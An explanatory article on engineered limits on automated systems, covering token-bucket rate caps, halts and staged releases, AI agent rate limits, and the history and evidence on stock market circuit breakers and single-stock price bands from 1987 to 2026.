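# Circuit breakers, speed bumps and staged rollouts as limits on automated systems

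## How automated systems are slowed without a human deciding each step

Many automated systems have built-in rules that slow or stop them while they run. A stock exchange's computers suspend trading when prices fall too far. A bank's software declines a card payment above the daily limit. A website stops answering a visitor who sends hundreds of requests in a few seconds. A software company sends an update to a small share of its customers before sending it to the rest. In each case, the system works too fast for anyone to supervise every action, so people set limits in advance on how fast or how far it can go.

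An *engineered limit*, which engineers often call a *throttle*, is any built-in rule that slows, caps or stops an automated system without a person deciding each step. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build, defend and test software, describes how this works in computer security, where a machine may be leaking data and there is no time to ask anyone before cutting it off. In the paper's account, an accountable person decides in advance which class of actions the software may take at full speed, and within what bounds. The organisation must be able to reverse any such action within a time it can tolerate. The software needs approval for any action outside that class, and cannot take the action if there is no time to wait for approval.

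### Five forms of limit

A *rate cap* limits how many actions, or how much value, may pass per unit of time, as a signal on a motorway slip road does when it releases one car per green light. A *total cap* limits the cumulative number or value of actions, however slowly they come. For example, a prepaid phone card with ten pounds on it runs out whether the owner talks for one evening or makes a short call each month. A rate cap never runs out, so a limit of one action a minute, which sounds slow, still allows 525,600 actions a year.

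A cap can limit either a total or a rate, depending on the period considered. Anthropic sells access to its Claude language models to organisations whose own programs send requests to them. According to its *Rate limits* page, a customer on the "Start" tier may send up to 4,000 requests a minute to some models and spend up to $500 in a calendar month. The request limit is a rate cap. The spending limit is a total cap within the month, but over several years it is a rate cap of $500 a month because it resets each month.

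A *delay* is a fixed wait before each action takes effect. Some mail programs hold every message for half a minute so that the writer can cancel it. A delay need not reduce the number of actions. Someone who writes fifty messages a day still sends fifty, each thirty seconds late.

A *halt* is a complete stop. A measured condition, the *trigger*, sets it off, and a rule or a person lifts it. The circuit breaker in a household fuse box cuts the current when too much flows, and the current stays off until someone pushes the switch back. Stock exchanges use the same name for their trading halts. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), a working paper from the European Union's securities regulator, defines these as mechanisms that monitor the market continuously and trigger a halt on the price or its variation. Sometimes a halt goes off when nothing harmful was happening, which makes it a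 *false halt*. ("Circuit breaker" also names a software pattern for cutting off calls to a failing service and a method of training language models, and neither is the subject here.)

A *staged release* gives a change to a small share of users or machines first, and widens it only if the measurements stay good. Phone makers often send a new version of their operating system to a few per cent of phones on the first day. Engineers call the first group the *canary*, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. A staged release takes time, as a delay does, but it also lets engineers see how the change performs in use before more people receive it.

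### Four choices behind every limit

Anyone who builds a limit has to decide what to measure, what value triggers the limit, whom it covers and how it ends. Separate industries have arrived at much the same set of decisions. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Questionnaire on Circuit-Breakers for Q4 2008* (2008) asked stock exchanges for the reference price used in the calculation, the threshold, the stocks affected and the length of the suspension. Cloudflare filters traffic for websites, and its *Rate limiting parameters* describes settings for which requests count, how many may arrive in a given period, which requests share a counter and how long the block lasts.

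The measure is the easiest part of a limit to get wrong without noticing, because it may not track what the designer wanted to control. Anthropic caps the amount of text that customers may send per minute, but by default it doesn't count text that its servers have already stored from an earlier request. If the limit is 2 million units a minute and four-fifths of the text comes from storage, a customer can send 10 million units a minute. This makes sense for protecting computing capacity, but it would be a poor way to limit how much a customer's program can get done. Cloudflare lets customers choose a measure closer to what concerns them. They can score requests by how much work they take to handle, or count them by the website's response, so that a login page could count only failed attempts.

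A low threshold produces false halts, and a high one lets more harm through before a halt. *Circuit Breakers*, a 2016 survey of trading venues by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, separates rule-based triggers from those that leave the decision to an official. The Ljubljana Stock Exchange had one of each in 2008. A move of more than 3% in a single stock automatically interrupted trading in it. Only this interruption was strictly an engineered limit, because a 10% move in the index could stop the whole market only after the exchange's management confirmed it.

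Whom a limit covers depends on what the system treats as one actor. Anthropic counts by organisation, so all of a customer's programs share one allowance. Cloudflare's customers can count by network address, cookie, country and many other attributes, but each method fails in some cases. People in one office often share a network address, so one heavy user can exhaust the allowance for everyone there. Counting by cookie separates them, but visitors who refuse or clear cookies all share one counter, and Cloudflare warns that this can restrict innocent visitors. The opposite error, in which one actor gets a separate allowance for each of many addresses or accounts, is harder to fix.

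Limits end in different ways. Cloudflare lets a site either throttle a visitor's excess requests or block the visitor for a set duration. Suppose a site allows ten requests a second and a visitor sends fifteen. Throttling rejects the extra five and answers the other ten, while blocking rejects everything until the time is up, which is in effect a small halt for that one visitor. Anthropic's spending cap ends at midnight on the first day of the next month, or sooner if the customer asks for a higher limit and gets one, so how firm the cap is depends on whoever handles those requests.

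### The token bucket

The usual algorithm for a rate cap is the *token bucket*. Anthropic uses it, and so does Amazon's cloud business, according to AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway*. (The tokens are permits to act, and have nothing to do with the fragments of text that language models process.)

A program's actions can be limited with, for example, a bucket that holds at most 20 tokens and gains 2 every second. Each action uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the action cannot go ahead as normal. If the bucket is full, new tokens are discarded. Starting from a full bucket, the program can take 20 actions at once, and after that only 2 a second. In the first minute it can take at most 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 actions.

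*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, proves the general version. Suppose a bucket holds at most *B* tokens, starts full, and refills at *r* tokens a second, and each action uses one token. Then at most *rt* + *B* actions can happen by time *t*. The proof tracks the number of tokens left plus the number of actions so far, minus *rt*. This total starts at *B*. An action doesn't change it, because it removes one token and adds one to the action count. Refilling doesn't change it either, because tokens are added at the same rate that *rt* grows. If the bucket is full, new tokens are discarded and the total falls. The total therefore never exceeds *B*, and since the number of tokens can't be negative, the number of actions can't exceed *rt* + *B*.

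If a faulty program attempts 10 actions a second, the bucket loses 10 tokens and gains 2, so it drains by 8 a second. It is empty after two and a half seconds, by which time about 25 actions have gone through. After that, only 2 in every 10 attempts succeed. If the program then stops, the bucket refills in ten seconds and any extra tokens are discarded, so a whole night of inactivity adds nothing more. The limit of 140 actions therefore applies to any minute, not just the first. Over longer periods the bucket's size hardly matters, because nearly all of the 7,220 actions allowed in an hour, or the 172,820 allowed in a day, come from the refill.

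A simple way to limit an automated system is to count its actions, block any above a set number, and reset the count every hour. *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA*, an engineer's essay, gives the example of an allowance of 5,000 requests an hour. A buggy script can use the entire allowance immediately, and the account's owner then has to wait for the hour to end. The server may also receive all 5,000 requests at nearly the same time. A program that uses one hour's allowance at the end of that hour and the next hour's allowance right after the reset can get nearly 10,000 requests through in a few moments.

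The designer also has to choose what happens to an action when the bucket is empty. The textbook gives three options. The system can hold the action until a token arrives, which network engineers call shaping. It can discard the action, which they call policing. Or it can let the action through but mark it, so that equipment further along gives it low priority or drops it first when there is congestion. Shaping turns the rate cap into a queue, so every action eventually happens if the sender waits. Policing can have a similar effect, because programs commonly retry after a refusal (Anthropic's own client software does so automatically), so a refused action is often just delayed.

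Designers can also combine buckets. One with a small capacity and a fast refill can limit peaks, while another with a large capacity and a slow refill limits the long-run average. Or each actor can have its own bucket and all actors can share another. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for a toolkit that governs AI agents, uses individual and shared buckets. (An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools toward a goal, with little or no approval of single steps.) In the tutorial's example, each agent has a bucket that holds 20 tokens and refills at 10 a second, all agents share a bucket that holds 200 and refills at 100 a second, and a request needs a token from both. One agent can make at most 620 requests in the first minute. With only individual buckets, a hundred agents could make 62,000, in line with the textbook's rule that *N*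 capped flows together can reach *N* times the cap, but the shared bucket limits them to 6,200.

Products enforce limits somewhat less precisely than the algorithm's arithmetic suggests. AWS describes its limits as best-effort targets, not guaranteed ceilings. Cloudflare's counters are always specific to a data centre, so traffic that reaches several data centres is counted separately in each.

### What human pace does

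*Human pace* is the speed at which people can read, decide and act. When people carry out the work, it limits how fast the work gets done. Nobody designed this limit as a safeguard, but it is useful in at least three ways.

A token bucket caps a system's speed. A clerk who spends three minutes on each invoice processes 160 in an eight-hour day, and the bucket of 20 tokens lets through nearly as many in its first minute.

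Manual work also puts a judgement at each step. A clerk who enters a payment has to read it, and may notice that the supplier's bank account changed last week. Checking adds little work because the clerk is already there. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) make this point about programming in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*. They reviewed 20 academic and practitioner sources on slowing down software development and found that nearly all assume developers write the code themselves, so that time spent producing code is also time for reflection. AI agents produce code quickly, but reflection takes as long as it did before. Reichel and colleagues distinguish *speed*, output per unit of time, from *pace*, how that speed is spread over time. Running an agent at half speed all day may give its supervisor no better moment to step in, but a pause before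 the agent commits to a software component that all later work will depend on gives the supervisor that opportunity. Their paper is a proposal with a research plan, and they have not yet measured whether such pauses help.

Because people can only work so fast, scaling up manual work requires more of them. A firm that wants to process ten times as many payments by hand needs roughly ten times as many clerks. It has to find and pay them, and each one learns something about what the firm is doing and can object, resign or report it. Running another copy of a program takes more computing power but doesn't add anyone who could do the same. Ordinary office software reduced the need for extra staff decades ago, but it mostly took over the routine steps and left people to make the decisions between them.

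According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keeping a human in the loop is often impractical, sometimes because decisions happen too quickly, as in chat applications with millions of users. The report adds that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. Someone who approves every step without reading it slows the system down without exercising any judgement.

For both trading halts and AI agents, the question is whether an engineered limit can cap speed, supply judgement at each step, or create a need for more people. Capping speed looks the easiest. A fixed wait slows a fast worker proportionally more than a slow one. An hour's wait for authorisation adds 2.5% to a forty-hour task but makes a two-minute task take thirty-one times as long. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, reports simulations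 in which mandatory authorisation delays likewise slowed the most capable agents disproportionately. Whether the delay reduces harm depends on whether anyone notices the harm and stops it in the time gained.

It is more doubtful that these limits can replace human judgement. A token bucket lets a fraudulent payment through as readily as an honest one, though a halt or a staged release can give someone time to look. Whether the limits can replace the constraint of needing more people to do more work depends largely on what they cover. If each program has its own cap, the hundredth program is as easy to start as the first. Only a limit that covers all the programs together, like the shared bucket in Microsoft's toolkit, reduces the advantage of running more of them.

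## Market-wide trading halts

A market-wide halt stops trading in all of a country's stocks when an index of share prices falls by a set amount. The halt is triggered automatically, whether the fall is a panic or a sensible response to bad news, so people have to judge which it is during the pause. US exchanges adopted the first such rule after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987.

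A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that the disorder of October 1987 had itself worked as a set of improvised circuit breakers. Markets stop in a bad enough crash whether or not anyone has planned it, and the task force preferred a coordinated stop to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges' review of their circuit breaker rule, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), quotes the passage.

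Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, quotes two aims from the regulator's 1988 release on the rule. It should give everyone in the market a reasonable chance to learn of a large price move and respond to it, and allow time to restore a balance between buying and selling. Finding buyers matters because falling prices can lead to more selling. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare this to a bank run, in which people rush to withdraw their money because others are doing so. They call the circuit breaker the standard regulatory tool against such runs, but say it is poorly understood.

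### Forty years of moving the threshold

Under the 1988 rule, a 250-point fall in the Dow halted trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall halted it for two hours. Those falls were 12% and 19% of the index at the time, but a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises. In 1996 the exchanges halved the pauses because firms could by then handle large order imbalances more quickly. In January 1997 they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, which were about 5.4% and 8.5%.

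The circuit breaker first tripped at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 350 points, by then a fall of only 4.54%. Trading stopped for half an hour. In the 24 minutes after it resumed at 3:06, the index lost another 200 points. That set off the 550-point trigger, and because it was so late in the day, the rule closed the market until the next morning.

Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little evidence that buyers had been running out, so this was close to a pure false halt. The rule may even have added to the selling. The Working Group reported that people in the industry believed the two triggers were too close together, and that the prospect of the market closing for the day pressured investors to sell once the first pause ended.

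In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and set them much higher, at 10%, 20% and 30%. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering the breaker. A 10% drop would not have triggered it either, because the rule allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. This time the consensus was that a halt would have helped, so the thresholds came back down. With so few crashes to learn from, the exchanges each time corrected the error of the most recent one.

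### The present rule

The SEC approved today's thresholds in 2012, and they took effect in 2013. They are based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, which covers more of the market than the Dow.

- If it falls 7%, to 6,510, trading in all US stocks and stock options stops for 15 minutes.
- If it falls 13%, to 6,090, trading stops for another 15 minutes.
- If it falls 20%, to 5,600, the market closes for the rest of the day.

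The 15-minute halts apply only from the opening at 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day, so a 7% fall at 3:26 p.m. does not halt trading. A 20% fall at any time during the trading day closes the market.

The services that distribute US share prices receive a new value of the index every second. When the index crosses a threshold, they send a message to the exchanges, which stop trading in the stocks they list. After 15 minutes, trading in each stock restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and matches as many as it can at a single price.

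### March 2020

The 7% trigger fired four times in eight trading days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The 13% and 20% triggers have never fired. The Working Group gives these figures, all of them changes from the previous day's close:

| Date | Halt began | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
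| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halt on 9 March came late. The official index uses each stock's last regular trade, or the previous day's closing price if the stock hasn't traded yet that day. The New York Stock Exchange opens its stocks partly by hand, which can take minutes. A fund that tracks the index was already down 7% at about 9:10. Connault calculates that an index built from current prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01, more than four minutes before the official one did.

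The SEC asked the exchanges to work with FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to study the four halts. They took advice from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four trading firms, so the people who ran and used the breaker were also judging it. They compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the other turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May. Among other things, they measured how many shares traded in the auctions, how many were offered or sought at the best prices, and how much quoted prices moved from one second to the next.

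The halt mechanism worked. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January, so buyers and sellers had not left the market. Quoted prices were more volatile than usual on the four days, but soon after trading resumed their volatility fell to the level of the surrounding weeks. The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

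The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than the evidence that they worked mechanically. There was no comparison with equally bad mornings without a halt. The group notes that the first 15 minutes of the day are often the most volatile, so some of the calm would probably have come anyway. Prices also kept falling after all four halts, although the rule was not designed to prevent that. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is more sceptical. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning as the index neared the trigger and would probably have been fine without the halts.

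The group recommended making the thresholds permanent without changing them. Because the index was a single point of failure, the group wanted an independent organisation to calculate a backup. It also wanted an annual test in which the more important trading firms would show that they could handle a halt. Finally, it recommended that exchanges reduce the number of trades that reach the public record after a halt begins.

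The group rejected switching the breaker off for the first few minutes of the day. The trading firm Optiver objects in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that on 16 March the market held one auction at the open and another 15 minutes later, a delay it considers needless. Optiver proposes measuring falls from the day's opening prices instead. The group replied that a future shock might arrive at 9:29, and that traders had got used to a simple rule.

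Optiver also criticizes the price limit on index futures, which trade through the night. In March 2020, outside stock market hours, these contracts could not trade more than 5% below the previous close. On several nights they fell to that limit and stayed there while the fund that tracks the same index kept falling, until the two prices were more than 2% apart. That October, CME, the Chicago futures exchange, widened the limit to 7%. It also began reopening futures five minutes before stocks after a halt, to give stock traders a reference price.

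### What people do during the pause

On each of the four days, staff at the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call before the index had fallen 7%. Officials from the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses joined, and the line stayed open until every stock was trading again. CME relied on the call because it did not receive the automatic message. Its staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard the announcement, about a minute late, and some 4,400 contracts traded before then.

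Traders can submit, change and cancel orders during a US halt, but the exchanges don't match them, so bids and offers that would normally trade immediately accumulate. Connault gives the example of a large fund on Nasdaq just before it reopened on 9 March. The highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187, with about 25,000 shares on each side that could trade at around $193. The reopening auction has to set a single price from these orders.

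Outsiders can't easily see how much human judgement is involved in this. Connault points out that computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction, so a pause of that length only makes sense if people use it. He found moments when many orders disappeared together with no other activity, which looks like manual intervention, but he leaves the question to traders. The group's evidence is also indirect. Stocks reopened fastest on 18 March, and the group suggests this was partly because firms had already been through three halts.

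Some people also get more information than others during a halt. The public price feed carries almost no updates, since there are no trades to report, but the exchanges' own feeds, which firms must subscribe to separately, continue in nearly full detail. This conflicts with the 1988 aim of giving everyone a chance to see what was going on.

### The magnet effect

Many traders suspect that a breaker draws prices towards its trigger because people rush to sell before the halt locks them in, which is known as the *magnet effect*. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a mathematical model of a stock market with and without a breaker, and worked out how the effect could arise among investors who behave reasonably.

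Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so holding shares through one is riskier than holding them on an ordinary day. As prices near the threshold, some holders sell to avoid that risk, and buyers want a lower price for taking it on. The lower price brings the halt closer, which gives the remaining holders more reason to sell. In the model, prices therefore become increasingly volatile as they approach the threshold, and a halt becomes more likely.

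The researchers then looked for this pattern in S&P 500 futures trades between 2013 and 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, prices became more volatile at an accelerating rate, trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely, which fits the model. But for most of the period the distance was simply 7% minus the day's fall, and big falls tend to bring frantic trading whether or not a breaker exists. The effect of approaching a threshold is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the fall itself in such data.

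In the model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). The effect depends on how much of the trading is irrational speculation, which a halt usefully interrupts, and how much is investors sharing risk with one another, which a halt prevents.

The World Federation of Exchanges' *Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022) uses detailed records of trades and quotes to compare conditions before and after each of the four halts of March 2020. It covers the smallest companies in the S&P 500 and similar companies just outside it. After the halts, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, with no significant difference between the two groups. Just before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush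 to get out. However, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single stock. The federation is the exchanges' trade body, and its chief executive presented the paper as proof that the breakers work.

Both findings could be true, because the two teams studied different things. Chen and colleagues ask how a market with a breaker differs from one without, and their data cover seven years in which the market mostly stayed far from the threshold. The federation studied the minutes around four halts. On three of those days, stocks had been trading for less than six minutes when the halt came, and on 16 March for only one second, so there was little trading before the halt to study. Traders who wanted to sell before the halt had probably tried to do so overnight, in futures, or in the trading before the open. Only on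 18 March did the market fall towards the threshold over a long period during the day.

The futures data also contain few observations near the triggers, where they matter most. Between 2013 and the Working Group's report in 2021, the S&P 500 fell 6% or more on only five days, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. On two of them it came close to a trigger and then recovered, after falling 6.07% on 11 March (the trigger was 7%) and 12.18% on 16 March (the next trigger was 13%). The group took these near misses as evidence against a magnet effect. They do show that a halt isn't inevitable when the index nears a trigger, but a magnet effect would only make a halt more likely, and two near misses are weak evidence against that. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which would prevent investors from trading until the next day.

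### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in its stock market the previous year. A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker paused trading on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four days, and both times the market went on to fall 7% and closed. The authorities withdrew the breaker almost immediately.

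China's halts in January 2016 are the strongest case against market-wide halts, and they resemble the US halts of October 1997. China's thresholds were low and only two percentage points apart, against six in the United States, and the higher one shut the market until the next morning. If traders fear being trapped by a halt, that fear should have been greatest after the first pause, when one more small drop would close the market. An SEC advisory subcommittee reported in 2016 that there was some evidence of such fear, with selling growing heavier near 7% as people tried to trade before the close. It wanted to raise the first US trigger back to 10%. The only subcommittee member who also served on the later working group dropped the idea after March 2020.

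In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues studied prices and traders' behaviour on the two days and also judged the breaker a failure. But two days of trading cannot show how much of the fall would have happened without the breaker. Chen argues that because prices in China's market normally move a lot, its threshold was too tight and should have been wider than the one in the United States. He also told Vereckey that price alone is probably a poor trigger and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading.

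### Halts in 2025 and 2026

The US circuit breaker does not appear to have halted trading since March 2020. According to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026), the index lost nearly 6% on 4 April 2025, and its worst day since then was a 4.36% fall on 5 November 2026. The breaker's thresholds also seem unchanged.

South Korea's exchange has halted trading much more often. Its first circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI index has been down 8% for a minute. The halt on 7 July 2026 was the sixth of the year and only the twelfth ever, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported eight halts that year by 29 July, the last amid doubts about technology companies' spending on AI.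 Another followed on 15 October. A breaker that triggers this often is managing ordinary swings in a volatile market, which Chen warns against. Korean traders can also do less during a halt than American traders. They can cancel orders but not enter new ones, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), and a ten-minute auction follows.

Some exchanges single out automated trading. On the morning of 7 July, the Korean exchange blocked computer-driven sell orders for five minutes, more than three hours before the full halt. When Thailand's index fell 8.01% on 4 March 2026, the exchange stopped trading until the afternoon session. It then asked its members to keep their trading programs switched off until the close (MGR Online, *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด*, 2026).

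Brazil's exchange, B3, departed from its published rule on 26 October 2026, the day after President Lula's re-election. The rule stops trading for 30 minutes after a 10% fall and for an hour after a 15% fall, and lets B3 decide what to do at 20%. B3 announced a halt before the market opened because provisional auction prices pointed to a fall of more than 20%. Trading then resumed, and at 10:55 the index was down 16.35% with no second halt. When reporters asked why, B3 said the next halt would come at 20%, according to Exame's *B3 acionou circuit breaker na pré-abertura com Ibovespa indicando queda* (2026). By mid-afternoon the loss had narrowed to 14.93%.

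## Price bands and pauses for single stocks

Besides halting the whole market, US exchanges limit how far a single stock's price can move within a few minutes. They set a *price band*, the range within which the stock may trade, and pause trading in it for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of that range. They adopted this system after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the market-wide breaker did not trip and a five-second halt in one futures contract seemed to reverse the fall in prices.

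### The Flash Crash

Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. They traced the crash to one investment firm, which set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500), worth about $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. Investors were already nervous about Greece that afternoon. The firm's program sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, although the firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

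The program capped its selling rate by aiming to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. But high-frequency trading firms were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume without adding buyers who meant to keep the contracts. The higher volume made the program sell faster. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over those 13 minutes, investors trading for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000.

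At 2:45:28 the contract fell 12.75 points in half a second, and CME's computers halted trading in it for five seconds. CME's rule triggers a halt when a chain of automatic sell orders threatens to push the price too far. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose nearly 4% within three minutes, as Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on CME's behalf.

CME Group (2010) credited the halt with the recovery and urged other markets to adopt something similar. The timing makes CME's account plausible, though the price might have turned then anyway. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51, so the halt must have worked by letting buyers in rather than by stopping the seller. Five seconds is too short for people to study anything, so most of the new buy orders probably came from other programs. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the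 halt had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

Individual stocks had no such protection. While the futures recovered, buyers disappeared from many shares and funds, and some traded for a penny. The regulators counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% above or below those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

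### How a band works

The exchanges first responded by pausing any stock that moved 10% within five minutes, but the pause began only after someone had traded at the bad price. In April 2011 they proposed the present system, *limit up-limit down*, which blocks such trades in advance. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, and it became permanent on 11 April 2019.

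Each stock's price band extends a set percentage above and below a reference price. The reference price starts as the opening price on the exchange that lists the stock. After that it is the average price of trades over the last five minutes, but it changes only when the new average differs from the old reference by at least 1%. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, describe the band widths in force in 2015. Large stocks and actively traded funds belonged to "Tier 1", and most others to "Tier 2".

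| Type of stock | Band for most of the day | First 15 and last 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| Tier 2, above $3 | 10% | 20% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 40% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.30 or 150%, whichever is less |

When the SEC made the system permanent, it also ended the doubling of the bands at the open.

Take a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $50 at midday. Its band runs from $47.50 to $52.50.

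1. A large sell order arrives and uses up every offer to buy down to $47.50. The next buyer is bidding $46, but the exchange can't carry out that trade because $46 is outside the band.
2. The cheapest shares on sale are now at $47.50, the edge of the band. This is a *limit state*, and it can last up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares offered at $47.50, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading continues.
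3. If neither happens, the listing exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes. It applies on every exchange and to trading off the exchanges.
4. The listing exchange reopens the stock with an auction. If the auction price is $46, that becomes the new reference price, and the band moves to between $43.70 and $48.30.

The stock can therefore keep falling, one band at a time. It can also fall a long way without a pause if it falls slowly. Suppose it loses 50 cents a minute, with trades spread evenly. The five-minute average is then about $1.25 above the current price, and the 1% rule can leave the reference price roughly another 50 cents higher. The current price is still inside the band, so the stock can lose $5, or 10%, in ten minutes without a pause. A sudden drop of half that size would have reached the edge of the band. The band works much like a limit on how fast the price can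 change, whereas the market-wide breaker measures the total fall since the previous day's close.

The rules also have a gap. If the best bid for the $50 stock is $46 and the cheapest shares on sale cost $48, nobody can sell to the bidder. But the $48 price is inside the band, so the stock isn't in a limit state and the 15-second clock doesn't start. This *straddle state* can last all day unless the listing exchange chooses to declare a pause, and by late 2016 no exchange had ever done so.

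### 24 August 2015

The price bands and pauses had their hardest test on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, after fears about China's economy had driven down share prices in Asia. The main account is an SEC staff research note, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its summary.

Before the open, S&P 500 futures fell 5% and hit their own price limit, so trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the largest fund that tracks the index, opened down 5.2%, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. Over the whole day, the bands set off 1,278 pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports from the note that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products and the other 220 were in ordinary shares and other securities. Compliance Week (2016)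 mistakenly wrote that more than 1,200 stocks and funds had halted, which is roughly the number of pauses. The funds that paused did so about three times each on average, and 80% of exchange-traded products never paused.

Most of these products were *exchange-traded funds* (ETFs). An ETF holds a basket of stocks or other assets, and its own shares trade like a stock. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need to know what the basket is worth and be able to trade it.

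That morning both were difficult. The New York Stock Exchange's partly manual opening was slow, and by 9:35 only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks had opened. Other exchanges were trading the remaining stocks, but without a price from the main opening auction as a guide. Trading firms offered to buy and sell far less than usual. The number of exchange-traded product shares available near the best prices was more than 90% below normal, while trading volume in them was at least five times normal. Many sellers had also placed market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

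The largest fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile even though every Nasdaq stock opened on time, so late openings don't explain all of the volatility.

The pauses then hindered the recovery. Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that about 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. If a fund reopened at $35 when its basket was worth $48, the 10% band then in force let it trade no higher than $38.50. Buyers trying to correct the price hit that limit and set off another pause. According to ICI, the fund industry's association, some pauses came within a minute of the stock or fund opening or reopening.

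The effects that morning were uneven, even among three funds that track the S&P 500. *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), which the SEC commissioned from the consulting firm Cornerstone Research and published, found that SPY and a Vanguard fund followed the futures fairly closely and never paused. The iShares fund, which holds the same companies, strayed far from the futures and paused twice. Between the pauses, the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times for the other two funds.

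When an ETF pauses, trading in options on it stops too. Cornerstone found that these options also went longer without firm prices after their fund had resumed trading. But when options on the iShares fund were trading, their bid-ask spreads were about as narrow as those of options on the other two funds. Pausing one fund did less harm when options traders could use the futures and the rival funds to work out what the index was worth.

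A five-second halt in E-Mini futures was enough in 2010, but five-minute pauses in ETFs often weren't in 2015. This may be because E-Mini futures were the main guide to the value of the index, and a short halt let buyers return to them. A paused ETF depended on prices from other markets, and many of those prices were late or came from markets that were thinly traded or paused themselves. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes the view that five minutes didn't give the underlying markets time to settle, so some funds quickly paused again.

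### Which funds paused

Gerig and Murphy, two SEC economists, looked for what the paused funds had in common. Of the 1,569 ETFs trading that day, 302 paused. The economists excluded funds with unusual bands or missing data, leaving a sample of 926, of which 231 paused. Of those, 180 first paused in the opening 15 minutes, even though the bands were then twice their normal width.

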